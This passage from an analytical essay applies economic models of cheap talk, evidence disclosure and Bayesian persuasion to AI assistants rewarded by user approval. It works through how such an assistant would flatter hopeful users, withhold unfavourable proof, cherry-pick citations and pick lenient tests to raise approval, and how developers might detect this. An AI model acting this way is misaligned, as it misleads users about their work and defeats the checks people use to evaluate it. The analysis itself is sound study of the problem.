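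The intuition behind the test is that an upward-biased sender has little reason to claim the worst, so the receiver should believe a sender who does. Chen and colleagues also support the test by changing the game slightly. In one variant, the sender has a small chance of always telling the truth, and the receiver has a small chance of taking every message literally. In another, the sender faces a small penalty for lying. As these chances or penalties shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones that pass the test, provided that the sender never sends a lower message in a better state. Both variants plausibly apply to AI assistants, because developers also reward them for accuracy and some users take them at their word.

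Gordon and colleagues select the same equilibrium by assuming a shared language, in which both sides treat the messages as ordered from worse to better. If the players repeatedly discard strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, only the most informative equilibrium remains, again under the regularity condition. Play also converges to this equilibrium when each side keeps responding optimally to the other's last strategy.

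In the selected equilibrium, an upward-biased sender uses only the highest messages. With b = 0.12 and a five-word scale from "terrible" to "excellent", the assistant would call every script either "good" or "excellent". A user who understood this would take "good" to mean that the script handles about 13% of her records.

### When only the reaction counts

These arguments can't help when babbling is the only equilibrium, and an assistant rewarded for approval alone is close to that situation. As accuracy counts for less relative to approval, the bias b grows without limit. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies this extreme, where the sender's payoff depends on what the receiver does but not on the state. Here the receiver is the user, and her rating can count as part of what she does.

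The analysis relies on the condition that every message the sender uses in equilibrium earns the same payoff. If one message earned more, the sender would use it in every state.

Under graded approval, the rating equals the user's posterior, so every message must leave her with the same posterior. Since posteriors average out to the prior, that posterior must equal the prior. The doubtful user stays at 0.3 and the confident user at 0.7, whatever the assistant says. The same holds for any rating that strictly increases with the posterior.

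Under threshold approval, every message must be equally likely to earn a thumbs-up. The doubtful user can't approve every message, because her posterior would then always be at least 1/2, and it must average 0.3. So she approves none and always drops the plan. Her belief can still change. A third of messages could leave it at 0.1 and the rest at 0.4, because these average to 0.3 and neither earns approval. The confident user's belief could end up at 0.5 half the time and at 0.9 otherwise, and she would go ahead each time.

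Both users therefore remain right 70% of the time, as they would with no assistant. Lipnowski and Ravid likewise find that when a think tank wants a lawmaker to pass a single reform, neither side can do better than with no information. The policy of flattering one unsound plan in five is not an equilibrium, because the assistant would earn more by answering "sound" than "unsound".

The information that the assistant still conveys under threshold approval could help the user with some other choice. For example, the confident user might make a backup at a posterior of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The assistant loses no reward by telling her this much, because it doesn't affect her approval.

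Babbling may be avoidable if approval depends on the user's belief in some other way. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker whose fee grows with the amount an investor trades. If the investor's current holding is her best guess at the ideal holding, the broker can credibly tell her whether the ideal is above or below its median, since either answer leads to a trade of the same size. An assistant rewarded for changing users' plans in either direction would be in much the same position.

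When approval rewards agreement, an informative equilibrium can exist even though the assistant would earn more by babbling. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance between posterior and prior. If half of the assistant's answers move the confident user's belief from 0.7 to 0.4 and the other half move it to 1, each answer earns 0.7, so the assistant has no reason to switch between them. She drops the plan at 0.4 and goes ahead at 1, and is right 80% of the time. This is formally an equilibrium, but the assistant would get the full reward of 1 by leaving her belief unchanged. Wolitzky questions whether equilibria that the sender likes less than babbling are reasonable, because they ignore the sender's "right to remain silent", although standard refinements do not exclude them.

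### Comparisons

An assistant may make credible comparisons even when its absolute verdicts are uninformative. In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) prove that an expert whose preferences do not depend on the state can always make some credible comparative statement when there are several things to compare.

In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The buyer's values for each good and for buying neither are all equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer and earns 1 from any sale. The buyer learns nothing from praise for either good, because the seller would give it regardless. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, because both sales earn the same. The better good is worth 2/3 on average, so naming it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3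 and the buyer's average payoff from 0.625 to 0.722. Knowing both values exactly would raise that payoff to 0.75, so the comparison alone provides seven-ninths of the possible gain.

The same can happen in the running example. Suppose the user has two scripts, each independently sound with probability p, and will run at most one. She is right if she runs a sound script, or if she runs neither when neither is sound. The assistant names a sound script if there is one, and otherwise picks at random. The named script is then sound with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.91 for the confident user and 0.51 for the doubtful one. Both are above 1/2, so each user runs the named script. Naming either script earns the same approval, so the assistant has no reason to lie about which is better, whether approval is graded or threshold.

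The comparison raises the confident user's share of correct decisions from 70% to 91%. The doubtful user gains very little. Without advice she would run neither script and be right 49% of the time, and with it she is right 51% of the time. Yet she finds the comparison credible and persuasive, and under threshold approval it raises the assistant's thumbs-up rate with her from 0 to 100%.

Some comparison can work even when the options aren't equally attractive. Wolitzky's proof of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result can be pictured in two dimensions, such as the speed and reliability of a script. Any straight line through the range of possible scripts divides them into two groups, and the assistant could report which group contains the actual one. If one report earns more approval than the other, rotating the line half a turn swaps the groups and reverses the advantage. At some angle in between,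 the two reports must earn the same approval, so the assistant can report truthfully. The proof assumes that the receiver's action is her best estimate of the state. More generally, Lipnowski and Ravid show that the sender can convey some information whenever there are at least three states, though it may not change what the receiver does.

Rankings can also be credible when the sender does care about the state. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) show that the sender and receiver may agree on which of several actions should be higher, even if they disagree strongly about how high each should be. This agreement can make a full ranking credible, or a rougher sorting such as a stock analyst's "buy" and "sell" ratings.

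If the user hopes for one option, a recommendation of that option has to be less convincing. In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if at least 3/4 sure that it is the good one. The think tank gets a payoff of 1 if the first reform passes, 2 if the second passes and 0 if neither does. If the lawmaker always believed the think tank, it would always recommend the second reform.

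In the equilibrium they construct, the think tank recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also in a third of the cases where the first is good. A lawmaker who hears "second" is then 3/4 sure that the second reform is good, is indifferent between passing it and not, and passes it half the time. The think tank therefore expects to earn 1 from that recommendation, the same as from an honest "first". Under Wolitzky's payoffs for the lawmaker, the lawmaker gets a third of the benefit of full information. An assistant asked whether the user's draft is better than a colleague's could be in the same position as the think tank. The user can learn something from its answers if she acts less readily on "yours" than on "your colleague's".

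These equilibria may be fragile. The assistant is indifferent between its messages, so approval alone allows it to compare the scripts honestly but gives it no reason to. Yet the equilibria require its message to depend on a state that doesn't affect its reward. Wolitzky points out that if the sender slightly preferred some of the receiver's actions, that preference would seem to determine the message instead. For a trained assistant, a reward model that scored answers naming the first script slightly higher could be enough, since strong optimisation amplifies small differences. A small reward for accuracy would instead break ties in favour of the truth.

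### An adviser who cares about feelings

Communication can also fail when the sender's only aim is the receiver's wellbeing. *Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) models an adviser who wants to maximise the utility of someone whose feelings depend on what he expects to happen. If the adviser cannot reveal her information directly, she distorts decisions towards the action associated with good news. A doctor might choose a milder treatment because a stronger one would alarm the patient. But on average the patient would be better off without such distortions, and would even feel better, because his feelings depend on the outcomes he expects.

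A simplified version with the confident user shows how an assistant that tries to reassure her can leave her worse off. Suppose her wellbeing is 1 for a correct decision plus twice her posterior that the plan is sound, and the assistant's payoff equals her wellbeing. If she believed every answer, calling an unsound plan sound would lower her wellbeing by 1 through a bad decision but raise it by 2 through hope, so the assistant would call every plan sound. Once she understands this, hearing "sound" leaves her posterior at 0.7, and she goes ahead every time. Her average hope is the same as if she had always heard the truth, because correct posteriors average to the prior. But she is right only 70% of the time instead of 100%, so her average wellbeing is 2.1 instead of 2.4.

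Honest answers would be stable if hope had no more weight than the decision. By the same calculation, an assistant whose training reward adds graded approval to a reward for correct decisions can reveal everything in equilibrium as long as approval has no more weight than correctness.

Letting an adviser prove what she knows helps only partly. In *Emotional Agency*, an adviser who can prove her information does so when the news is good but pretends to know nothing when it is bad, unless that would lead to a very harmful mistake.

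### Babbling in a fluent assistant

An assistant babbles, in the economists' sense, when its answer to a question doesn't depend on the truth. If a user asks whether her script is ready to run, and the assistant would be just as likely to say yes if the script were going to delete half her records, its verdict tells her nothing about whether to run it. The reply can still be coherent and tailored to her. It might explain what each part of the script does, mention her business by name and match her tone. Parts of it may also be informative. For example, the assistant can explain a command accurately if the explanation doesn't affect her approval.

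The verdict may vary a great deal between users. An assistant could tell confident users that their plans are sound and doubtful users that theirs are not, without looking at any scripts. It would be right 70% of the time with both groups, as the users would be on their own. A developer who measured only accuracy might conclude that the assistant was using information from the scripts, when it was only repeating what each user already thought.

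A better test changes one thing at a time. A developer can keep the user's question the same and swap a sound script for an unsound one, then keep the script the same and change how hopeful the user sounds. If the verdict changes with the user's hopes but not with the script, the assistant is babbling. Approval figures may not reveal this, since a confident user who ignores the verdict still goes ahead and gives a thumbs-up every time.

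## Checkable evidence: when everything is revealed and when it is not

An assistant rewarded only for approval tends to babble when the user has only its word to go on. Suppose it can also attach proof to its answer, such as a test the user can run on a copy of her records. The assistant can't fake the proof, but it can omit it. With the same reward, it may now reveal everything it knows.

### How silence gives bad news away

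Suppose the user's script will tidy 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of her records correctly, each with equal probability. The assistant knows the figure and can prove it, and her rating rises with the share she expects. If the assistant never proved anything, she would expect 50%, so it would get a higher rating by proving a figure of 75% or 100%. It would then stay silent only at 0%, 25% or 50%, and she would expect 25% when it did, so the assistant would do better to prove 50% too. Her expectation after silence then drops to 12.5%, so the assistant also proves 25%. It now stays silent only at 0%, so a user who gets no proof concludes that the script will fail on every record.

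Economists call this *unravelling*. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can be vague, for instance by stating that a box contains at least six apples. A rational buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers can work this out without past experience of the seller, as long as they know that he has counted the apples and wants a high price.

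*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches the same result with a shorter argument. A salesman can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but can't misreport any of it. Since he could always report everything, what he chooses to report must leave the buyer's estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. A buyer who interprets reports correctly is right on average, so her estimate can be too high in some cases only if it is too low in others. Since it is never too low, it must always equal the estimate she would make from the full data.

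Milgrom also rules out babbling, because he finds it unreasonable to expect a buyer to ignore a report when the salesman shows her precise proof.

The argument needs several conditions:

- The assistant can't fake evidence.
- The user knows that the assistant has evidence.
- She knows in which direction it would like to move her belief.
- Its reward rises strictly as her belief moves in that direction.
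- Showing evidence costs the assistant nothing.
- She treats silence as bad news.

### A confident user who never asks for proof

In the two-state script example, where a plan is either sound or unsound, graded approval satisfies all of these conditions if the assistant can prove that a sound plan is sound. Proof earns a rating of 1 and silence earns less, so the assistant proves every sound plan, and silence means the plan is unsound. Both users are right every time, compared with 70% of the time when they have only the assistant's word. Their average ratings are the same as under babbling, so a developer who looked only at those averages could not tell the two outcomes apart.

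Under threshold approval, the doubtful user also learns everything. If she approved after silence, the assistant would stay silent about every unsound plan, so her posterior after silence could be at most 0.3, which is too low for her to approve. The assistant therefore has to prove that a plan is sound to get her approval.

The confident user already approves at her prior of 0.7. If the assistant never proves anything, she goes ahead and gives a thumbs-up every time, so proving a plan sound would earn nothing extra. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and so is full revelation. In other equilibria, the assistant proves only some of the sound plans. Out of 100 plans, 70 are sound. If the assistant proves up to 40 of them, the unproven plans still include at least as many sound ones as unsound ones, so she still approves when it is silent. If it proved more than 40, silence would no longer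 earn approval, and the assistant would have a reason to prove the remaining sound plans.

The assistant also earns more approval in the silent equilibrium than under full revelation, and a model that rarely proves that a sound plan is sound when training starts would gain nothing by doing so more often.

Harbaugh and To (2005) give another reason why senders may withhold good news when people already expect a lot of them. In their model, the receiver has some private information about the sender's quality. Among senders with good news, the worst are the most eager to report it, so reporting it can make a sender look bad. Harbaugh and To tested the idea by studying when university teachers call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines.

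### Which news needs proof

How sceptical a user should be, and about what, depends on what the sender wants her to believe. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) turn this into a general condition in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*. A sender in one state wants to *masquerade* as another if it would gain if the receiver believed the other state was true. A *worst case* for a set of states is a state in the set that the sender wouldn't want to masquerade as if it were in any of the others. A sceptical receiver who gets a vague message considers every state in which the sender could have sent it, and believes the worst case for that set.

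Full revelation is possible if every available message has such a worst case and the sender has, in each state, a distinct message whose worst case is that state. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when the receiver responds to any unexpected message by settling on a single state. Worst cases always exist if the sender's wishes to masquerade never form a cycle, such as wanting to pass for B in state A, for C in state B, and for A in state C.

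A reward that depends only on the user's belief can't produce a circle, because the states can be ranked by how much approval each would earn if she knew it to be true, and the assistant always prefers to pass for a higher one. An approval-seeking assistant's indifference to the truth makes it babble in cheap talk, but it doesn't create a circle here. The upward bias in Crawford and Sobel's model doesn't create one either, since their sender only ever wants to pass for a higher state. The theorem establishes that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, but there can be other equilibria, as the example of the confident user shows.

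The requirement about messages is harder to meet. When the assistant wants the user to believe that her plan is sound, it needs proof only for sound plans, because she can infer from silence that a plan is unsound. With software, faults are often easier to prove than soundness. A single line that deletes records can prove a script unsound, but proving it sound takes more than any single line. If the assistant can prove only faults, it gains nothing by proving them. It can stay silent about every plan, and neither user decides any better than she would on her own.

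The direction of the assistant's preferences matters just as much. Suppose the assistant earns approval from the doubtful user by agreeing with her. If she had to learn the truth, the assistant would prefer that the script be unsound, as she suspects. To extract the truth from this assistant, she would have to read silence as a sign that the script is sound, whereas with an assistant that feeds her hopes she should read it as a sign that the script is unsound. But there is also an equilibrium in which the assistant stays silent about every plan, and it earns more approval that way.

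Hagenbach and colleagues give an example in which the sender's bias is hidden. A receiver must choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. The sender has evidence about which policy is better and a private preference for one of them, and all four combinations of evidence and preference are equally likely. A user has much the same problem when she asks an assistant to choose between two database programs without knowing which one its training has led it to favour. If the evidence supports the program the assistant favours, the assistant shows it to her. Otherwise the assistant says nothing, and she can't tell which program is better. If she must still pick one, she chooses the better program three times in four overall.

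Full revelation is still possible in this example if the receiver would rather keep the status quo than guess, and if the sender prefers either policy to the status quo. The user could then respond to silence by buying neither program.

### Evidence that may not exist

Unravelling also fails if the user isn't sure that there is anything to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold forecasts that would move their company's share price. Some managers have no information and can't prove it, so investors who hear nothing don't know whether the manager is uninformed or hiding bad news. Smith derives Dye's result step by step in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

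Suppose the assistant has evidence on half of all plans, sound and unsound alike. Out of 100 plans brought by confident users, it proves that 35 of the 70 sound ones are sound. It stays silent about the other 35 and about all 30 unsound plans, even though it could prove a fault in 15 of them. The posterior after silence is 35/65, or about 0.54, so the confident user goes ahead. That posterior is correct even if she assumes that the assistant shows all its favorable evidence and hides the rest. Silence would make her drop a plan only if the assistant had evidence more than 4/7 of the time.

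For the doubtful user, the assistant's silence is consistent with 15 sound plans and 70 unsound ones, so her posterior probability that the plan is sound is about 0.18, and she drops it.

| User | Correct decisions if evidence always exists and the assistant shows it all | If evidence exists half the time and the assistant shows it all | If evidence exists half the time and the assistant hides bad news |
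|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful (p = 0.3) | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| Confident (p = 0.7) | 100% | 85% | 70% |

Hiding bad news does not hurt the doubtful user, because she would have dropped those plans anyway. The confident user bears the whole loss. If an assistant has evidence half the time and is free to leave it out, the confident user decides no better with it than without it.

A small doubt about whether evidence exists can protect a lot of bad news. Let the share of records that the script handles take any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and let u be the probability that the assistant has no evidence. It proves every share above some cut-off T and hides the rest. At the cut-off, proof and silence must earn the same, so T equals what the user expects after silence:

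T = [u × 0.5 + (1 − u) × T²/2] / [u + (1 − u) × T].

T is about 0.41 when u is 0.5 and 0.24 when u is 0.1. Even when u is 0.01, the assistant can hide the worst 9% of cases. According to Smith, the user's expectation after silence in this equilibrium is the lowest that any disclosure policy could justify, so she can't solve the problem by being more suspicious.

The ambiguous log in Lang and colleagues' installation example has this structure, because it could mean either that nothing failed or that the assistant hid a failure.

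### When proof has a price

Giving proof can also reduce the assistant's reward. The assistant may lose approval because a proof makes its answer longer, or its training may penalise the computing time that a test requires. Smith covers this case with a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, in which a firm pays a fixed cost c to disclose. With the share again uniform between 0 and 1, the cut-off T satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1 rating points, the assistant proves only shares above 0.2, and when it offers no proof, the user infers an average share of 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, the assistant never proves anything.

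In the two-state script under graded approval, complete silence is an equilibrium with the confident user if giving proof subtracts at least 0.3 from the assistant's payoff, because proof would raise her rating only from 0.7 to 1. With the doubtful user, the deduction must be at least 0.7. Under threshold approval, if silence already earns the confident user's thumbs-up, any deduction makes the assistant strictly better off never proving that a plan is sound.

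The reader may also need time and effort to understand the evidence. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who could explain his contribution to the study of ulcers only by putting the patient through years of medical training. The doctor could say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't check that. Similarly, a user who can't read code can't check an assistant's argument about it. A test that she can run and judge by its result suits her better.

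Grossman also shows that a seller doesn't need to prove quality if both sides can later observe whether the product failed. The seller can offer a warranty that covers the buyer's whole loss from a failure, so she doesn't need to know how likely failure is. She takes anything less as a sign that the seller expects the product to fail more often. The company behind an assistant could offer such a warranty for lost records, but the assistant itself could not.

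### Readers who trust silence

Even when evidence always exists and takes no effort to show, unravelling happens only if the reader draws the right conclusion when it is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. They recorded the players' actions and asked about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

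Senders also knew about this weakness. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Reward training could give an assistant a similar advantage without any beliefs about users, because the ratings reflect how people respond to an answer that leaves something out.

The script that handles 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the records shows how far this can stop unravelling. Suppose that 60% of users ignore the meaning of silence and still expect 50%, while the rest read it correctly. If the assistant hid only the 0% figure, it would earn an average rating of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 by staying silent, which is more than the 0.25 it could get by proving 25%. So it hides both of the lowest figures. It then earns 0.35 by staying silent, which is still less than it gets by proving 50%, so the unravelling stops there. When the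 assistant is silent, the trusting users expect 50% from a script that handles at most 25%. The sceptical users also lose something, because they can no longer tell a script that fails completely from one that handles a quarter of the records.

In the two-state example, failing to treat silence as bad news again hurts only the confident user. If she keeps her prior of 0.7 when the assistant offers no proof, she goes ahead with every unsound plan. The doubtful user who makes the same mistake keeps her prior of 0.3 and drops the plan, which is the right decision.

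An assistant's users probably need to be more sceptical than the laboratory receivers were, and they probably get less practice at it. They often don't know whether the assistant has any evidence to withhold, and they may never learn what an answer left out.

### Citations, searches and logs

Many assistants now search the web, run code and cite their sources. A citation is the nearest thing to verifiable disclosure in an ordinary answer, because the user can open the page and check the claim against it. But a citation is cheap talk if nobody checks it, because an assistant can cite a page that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

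A user who opens every link still can't see what the assistant found and didn't cite. Milgrom's result assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and a user can't verify that from a list of citations. Milgrom also finds that when the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data, the salesman in equilibrium shows the k most favourable.

Suppose the assistant finds ten independent pages about a plan and has room to cite three. Each page supports the plan with probability 0.6 if the plan is sound and 0.4 if it is unsound. If the three citations were a random sample and all supported the plan, the doubtful user's posterior would rise from 0.3 to 0.59 and she would go ahead. But the assistant chooses which pages to cite, and it can find at least three supporting pages for 99% of sound plans and 83% of unsound ones, so the correct posterior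 is only 0.34. If it had found thirty pages, three favourable ones would be almost no evidence that the plan is sound. Even if all the citations are real and accurate, a user who doesn't allow for the selection makes a worse decision than she would have made alone.

Records that the surrounding software produces, rather than the language model, come closer to meeting the conditions.

| What the user sees | Can the model fake it? | Does it reveal what the model left out? |
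|---|---|---|
| Citations in the answer | Yes, if she doesn't open them | No |
| The software's list of every page retrieved | No | Yes, except for pages that the model never searched for |
| The software's log of every test and its result | No | Yes, except for tests that the model never ran |
| The model's own summary of its searches and tests | Yes | No |

Even a log that shows only that a test was run can help, because the user then knows that a result exists. If the answer omits the result, the user can't mistake the assistant for one that had nothing to report. Under graded approval, this is enough to restart the unravelling.

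Two recent experiments with language models come close to these questions. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and had them act as the court. The models generally convicted more often when the evidence was stronger, and the larger models' beliefs correlated moderately with an approximate Bayesian calculation. But the experimenters varied only the order of the evidence and eventually showed all of it, so the court never had to consider what the prosecution might be withholding.

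Cheng and You studied models as senders in arguments over contested claims. They propose measuring how much each message conveys about the state, given the conversation so far, and treat low values as a sign of deliberate withholding. As in Dye's problem, a low value could equally come from a model that had nothing useful to say. To separate the two, an experimenter could give the sender a set of documents and vary whether the reader knows how many there are. If the sender withholds strategically, it should show more of the unfavourable documents when the reader knows the number.

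Even when the log is complete, the assistant still chooses what to look for. Suppose it can't judge the script without running a test, and the user will see any result. Under threshold approval, running the test raises its approval rate with the doubtful user and lowers it with the confident one. Training on approval would therefore teach it to test only the plans that users already doubt.

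## Committing to an answering policy: Bayesian persuasion

An assistant that must choose its tests before seeing any results is much like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion. Both commit to a rule before they learn the state, and the receiver knows the rule.

Babbling is no longer a problem under these conditions, because the announced rule determines what each message means and the receiver has no reason to ignore an informative one. How much she learns depends only on how much the sender wants her to know.

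### Choosing a spread of beliefs

The user acts on her posterior, so for the assistant an answering policy amounts to a list of posteriors and how often each one occurs. Her posteriors must average to her prior p. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction: the sender can produce any list with the right average. To leave her at posterior q with probability t, it sends the corresponding message with these probabilities:

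- if the plan is sound, q × t / p
- if the plan is unsound, (1 − q) × t / (1 − p).

The assistant's problem is to choose the list with the highest average approval, R(q).

With two states, we can solve this by plotting R(q) for every q from 0 to 1. If the assistant stays silent, the user keeps her prior p and the assistant earns R(p). If its policy produces two posteriors, one on each side of p, it earns the height at p of the straight line between the curve's points at those posteriors. The assistant wants the line that is highest at p. Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave envelope* of R, the lowest concave function that is nowhere below R. It looks like a string pulled tight over the curve. The envelope's height at p is the most that any policy can earn, so the assistant gains from saying something exactly when the envelope is above the curve at p.

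If R is convex (it bends upwards), every line between two points lies above the curve, and the highest one joins the two ends, q = 0 and q = 1, so full revelation is the best policy. If R is concave, every such line lies below the curve, and silence is best. If R is a straight line, every policy earns the same.

The user's own payoff, the larger of q and 1 − q, is V-shaped and therefore convex, so an assistant that shared her interests would tell her everything. The agreement payoff, 1 − |q − p|, is an upside-down V that peaks at her prior, p, so an assistant rewarded for agreement would commit to telling her nothing.

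When a user hopes to hear good news, the shape of R depends on how she uses the rating scale. R is convex if she saves high marks for near-certainty, as in R(q) = q², and concave if her marks rise quickly at the first sign of hope and then level off, as in R(q) = √q. With a thumbs-up, R jumps at a threshold, so it is neither convex nor concave. The table also includes a stricter user, who still goes ahead at a posterior of 1/2 but gives a thumbs-up only at 0.9 or above.

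| Rating scale | User | Average rating if told nothing | If told everything | Under the best policy for the assistant | Correct decisions under that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q² | Doubtful | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| q² | Confident | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |
| q | Doubtful | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 70% to 100% |
| q | Confident | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% to 100% |
| √q | Doubtful | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 70% |
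| √q | Confident | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Thumbs-up at 0.5 | Doubtful | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 70% |
| Thumbs-up at 0.5 | Confident | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 70% |
| Thumbs-up at 0.9 | Doubtful | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 97% |
| Thumbs-up at 0.9 | Confident | 0 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 92% |

A user who is harder to please than to convince does well with an assistant that commits to an answering policy. It still flatters her, but so rarely that she can rely on what it tells her. On the simple graded scale, the assistant earns the same average reward whether it reveals everything or stays silent, so any small additional reward decides which it does.

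### The doubtful user and the confident user

Under ordinary threshold approval, the doubtful user starts at 0.3 and gives a thumbs-up once her belief reaches 1/2. The concave envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at q = 0 to 1 at q = 1/2 and stays flat from there, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6. The line joins the posteriors 0 and 1/2, which average 0.3 only if she ends up at 0 in 40% of cases and at 1/2 in the other 60%. By the formula above, the assistant calls every sound plan "sound", and 3/7 of the unsound ones.

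Among 100 such users, 30 have sound plans and hear "sound". So do 30 of the 70 with unsound plans. A user who hears it has an even chance of being right, and she goes ahead. The assistant could not flatter any more than this, because one more false "sound" would push the posterior below 1/2 and lose all 60 thumbs-up at once. (At exactly 1/2 she is undecided, so a cautious assistant would stay just short of 3/7.)

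Approval rises from 0 to 60% because bad news doesn't lose the assistant any approval here. A user who hears "unsound" drops her plan, but she would have dropped it anyway.

She gains nothing. The 30 with sound plans and the 40 who hear "unsound" decide correctly, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as with no assistant. The assistant that flattered one unsound plan in five left her right 86% of the time, and the extra flattery eliminates that benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is typical. When the receiver has a limited number of actions and the sender's best policy leaves her uncertain, it almost always leaves her undecided between two of them, and advice that barely persuades her does not benefit her. She can still rely completely on hearing "unsound", because the assistant never says it about a sound plan.

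The assistant could achieve the same thing without saying anything false by choosing an easy test. Suppose it can run the script on a small sample of records, and it picks a sample on which all sound scripts and 3/7 of unsound ones pass. It reports the result truthfully and still gets its 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting the sender hide the result afterwards would change nothing, if the receiver knows which test the sender chose and the sender cannot fake the outcome.

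The assistant has nothing to gain from informing the confident user, because she already gives a thumbs-up every time. R is at its maximum at her prior, so silence is optimal. The assistant can also give her some information without losing approval, as long as no answer lowers her belief that her plan is sound below 1/2. At most, it could leave her belief at 1/2 in 60% of cases and make her certain that the plan is sound in the other 40%. She would still go ahead every time and be right 70% of the time.

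Commitment can even reduce what the user learns. When the assistant could prove a plan sound but could not commit, the doubtful user learned everything, because she took silence to mean the plan was unsound. Now suppose the assistant can prove both soundness and faults, and can commit. It announces that it will never prove a plan sound and will prove the fault in 40 of every 70 unsound plans. Out of every 100 plans, silence then covers 30 sound ones and 30 unsound ones, so she gives a thumbs-up when the assistant is silent. Approval doubles from 30% to 60%, while her share of correct decisions falls from 100% to 70%. This is how commitment can reduce disclosure in the framework of Fréchette and colleagues. The assistant keeps its promise and never says anything false, but she would have been better off if it could not commit.

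The 60% figure is also an upper limit for an assistant that cannot commit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never gains more from communication in any other game, whatever its ability to commit. If a developer found that more than 60% of users with a prior of 0.3 approved by this standard, at least some of them must be misinterpreting the answers.

### When the reward also counts accuracy

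The results are much better for the user who asks what share ω of her records the script will tidy. The assistant's reward in that example was w × a − (a − ω)², where a is the share she leaves to the script. She sets a to her best estimate of ω, and these estimates average to 1/2 under every policy, so the approval term contributes w/2 on average. Only the average accuracy term depends on the policy, and full revelation maximises it.

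A committed assistant therefore reveals the exact share however large w is. Without commitment, it could send only vague messages or none, because it was tempted to exaggerate in each case.

In the two-state example, whether commitment makes full revelation easier to achieve depends on the rating scale. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of λ for each correct decision, in addition to the user's approval. If approval is graded, the total reward is convex in the user's belief for any λ above zero, so a committed assistant reveals everything. Without commitment, full revelation requires a λ of at least 1. If the user instead gives a thumbs-up when their belief reaches 1/2, λ must be at least 1 with or without commitment. A developer who uses a thumbs-up button and a small accuracy reward therefore can't expect commitment to produce full revelation.

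### Committing on behalf of someone with feelings

An adviser with no interests of its own may also want to limit what it says. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2018) studies a benevolent adviser who commits to a policy for a listener whose beliefs directly affect her wellbeing. The concave envelope again gives the best policy, but the curve is now the listener's own wellbeing as a function of her beliefs.

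Lipnowski and Mathevet distinguish a listener's attitude to information itself from her desire to use it. She dislikes information for its own sake if, with her action held fixed, her wellbeing is concave in her posterior. She may still want it because she can use it, in which case her wellbeing becomes convex once she can choose the best action for each belief. In their example, a job candidate five minutes before a talk would rather not know whether her slides have embarrassing typos, unless she has a laptop to correct them. For listeners who dislike information for its own sake, they prove that the adviser can do no better than to recommend an action and leave out the odds.

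In the discussion of cheap talk, the hopeful user's wellbeing was 1 for a correct decision plus twice her posterior. Its expected value is convex in her posterior, so an assistant that cared about her and could commit to an answering policy would tell her the truth instead of reassuring her.

Another listener suffers when news moves her away from what she already thinks. Lipnowski and Mathevet model this as a penalty of ρ × |q − p| and find that the adviser should tell her either everything or nothing. Her wellbeing is convex on each side of her prior, so the best policy leaves her belief at 0, at 1 or at her prior. For both users in the script example, silence is worth 0.7 and full revelation 1 − 0.42ρ. The assistant should therefore tell them everything if ρ is below 5/7 and nothing if it is above, whereas an assistant that counted only the discomfort would never tell them anything.

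The oddest case is a patient who dislikes certainty about her health and whose illness, if likely enough, calls for stronger treatment than is available. Telling her only good news would not work, since she would take silence as bad news. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's solution, the doctor says "no treatment" only to healthy patients, but recommends the most aggressive option to some healthy patients as well as to the ill ones. With an even chance of illness and the paper's example values, about 18% of healthy patients get this false alarm, which leaves an ill patient 85% sure that she is ill rather than certain. So a kind adviser may also mislead, but with false alarms, whereas an assistant that seeks approval would give false good news.

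Lipnowski and Mathevet justify assuming commitment by pointing to regulators, who set disclosure rules before any case arises, and to laws that give patients access to their test results. In most conversations, neither kind of rule binds a chatbot, so its commitment would need another source.

### Whether training amounts to commitment

Training is the obvious candidate for committing to an answering policy. A company fixes a model's weights before any user asks a question, and the weights determine how likely each answer is in every situation. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model companies that each commit to a conversation rule, which specifies how to continue any conversation. They give the example of fixing the weights of one version of a language model and deploying it. Cheng and Reshidi argue similarly that a company cannot weigh each query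 as it arrives, but can decide at training time how its model turns what it learns into what it says.

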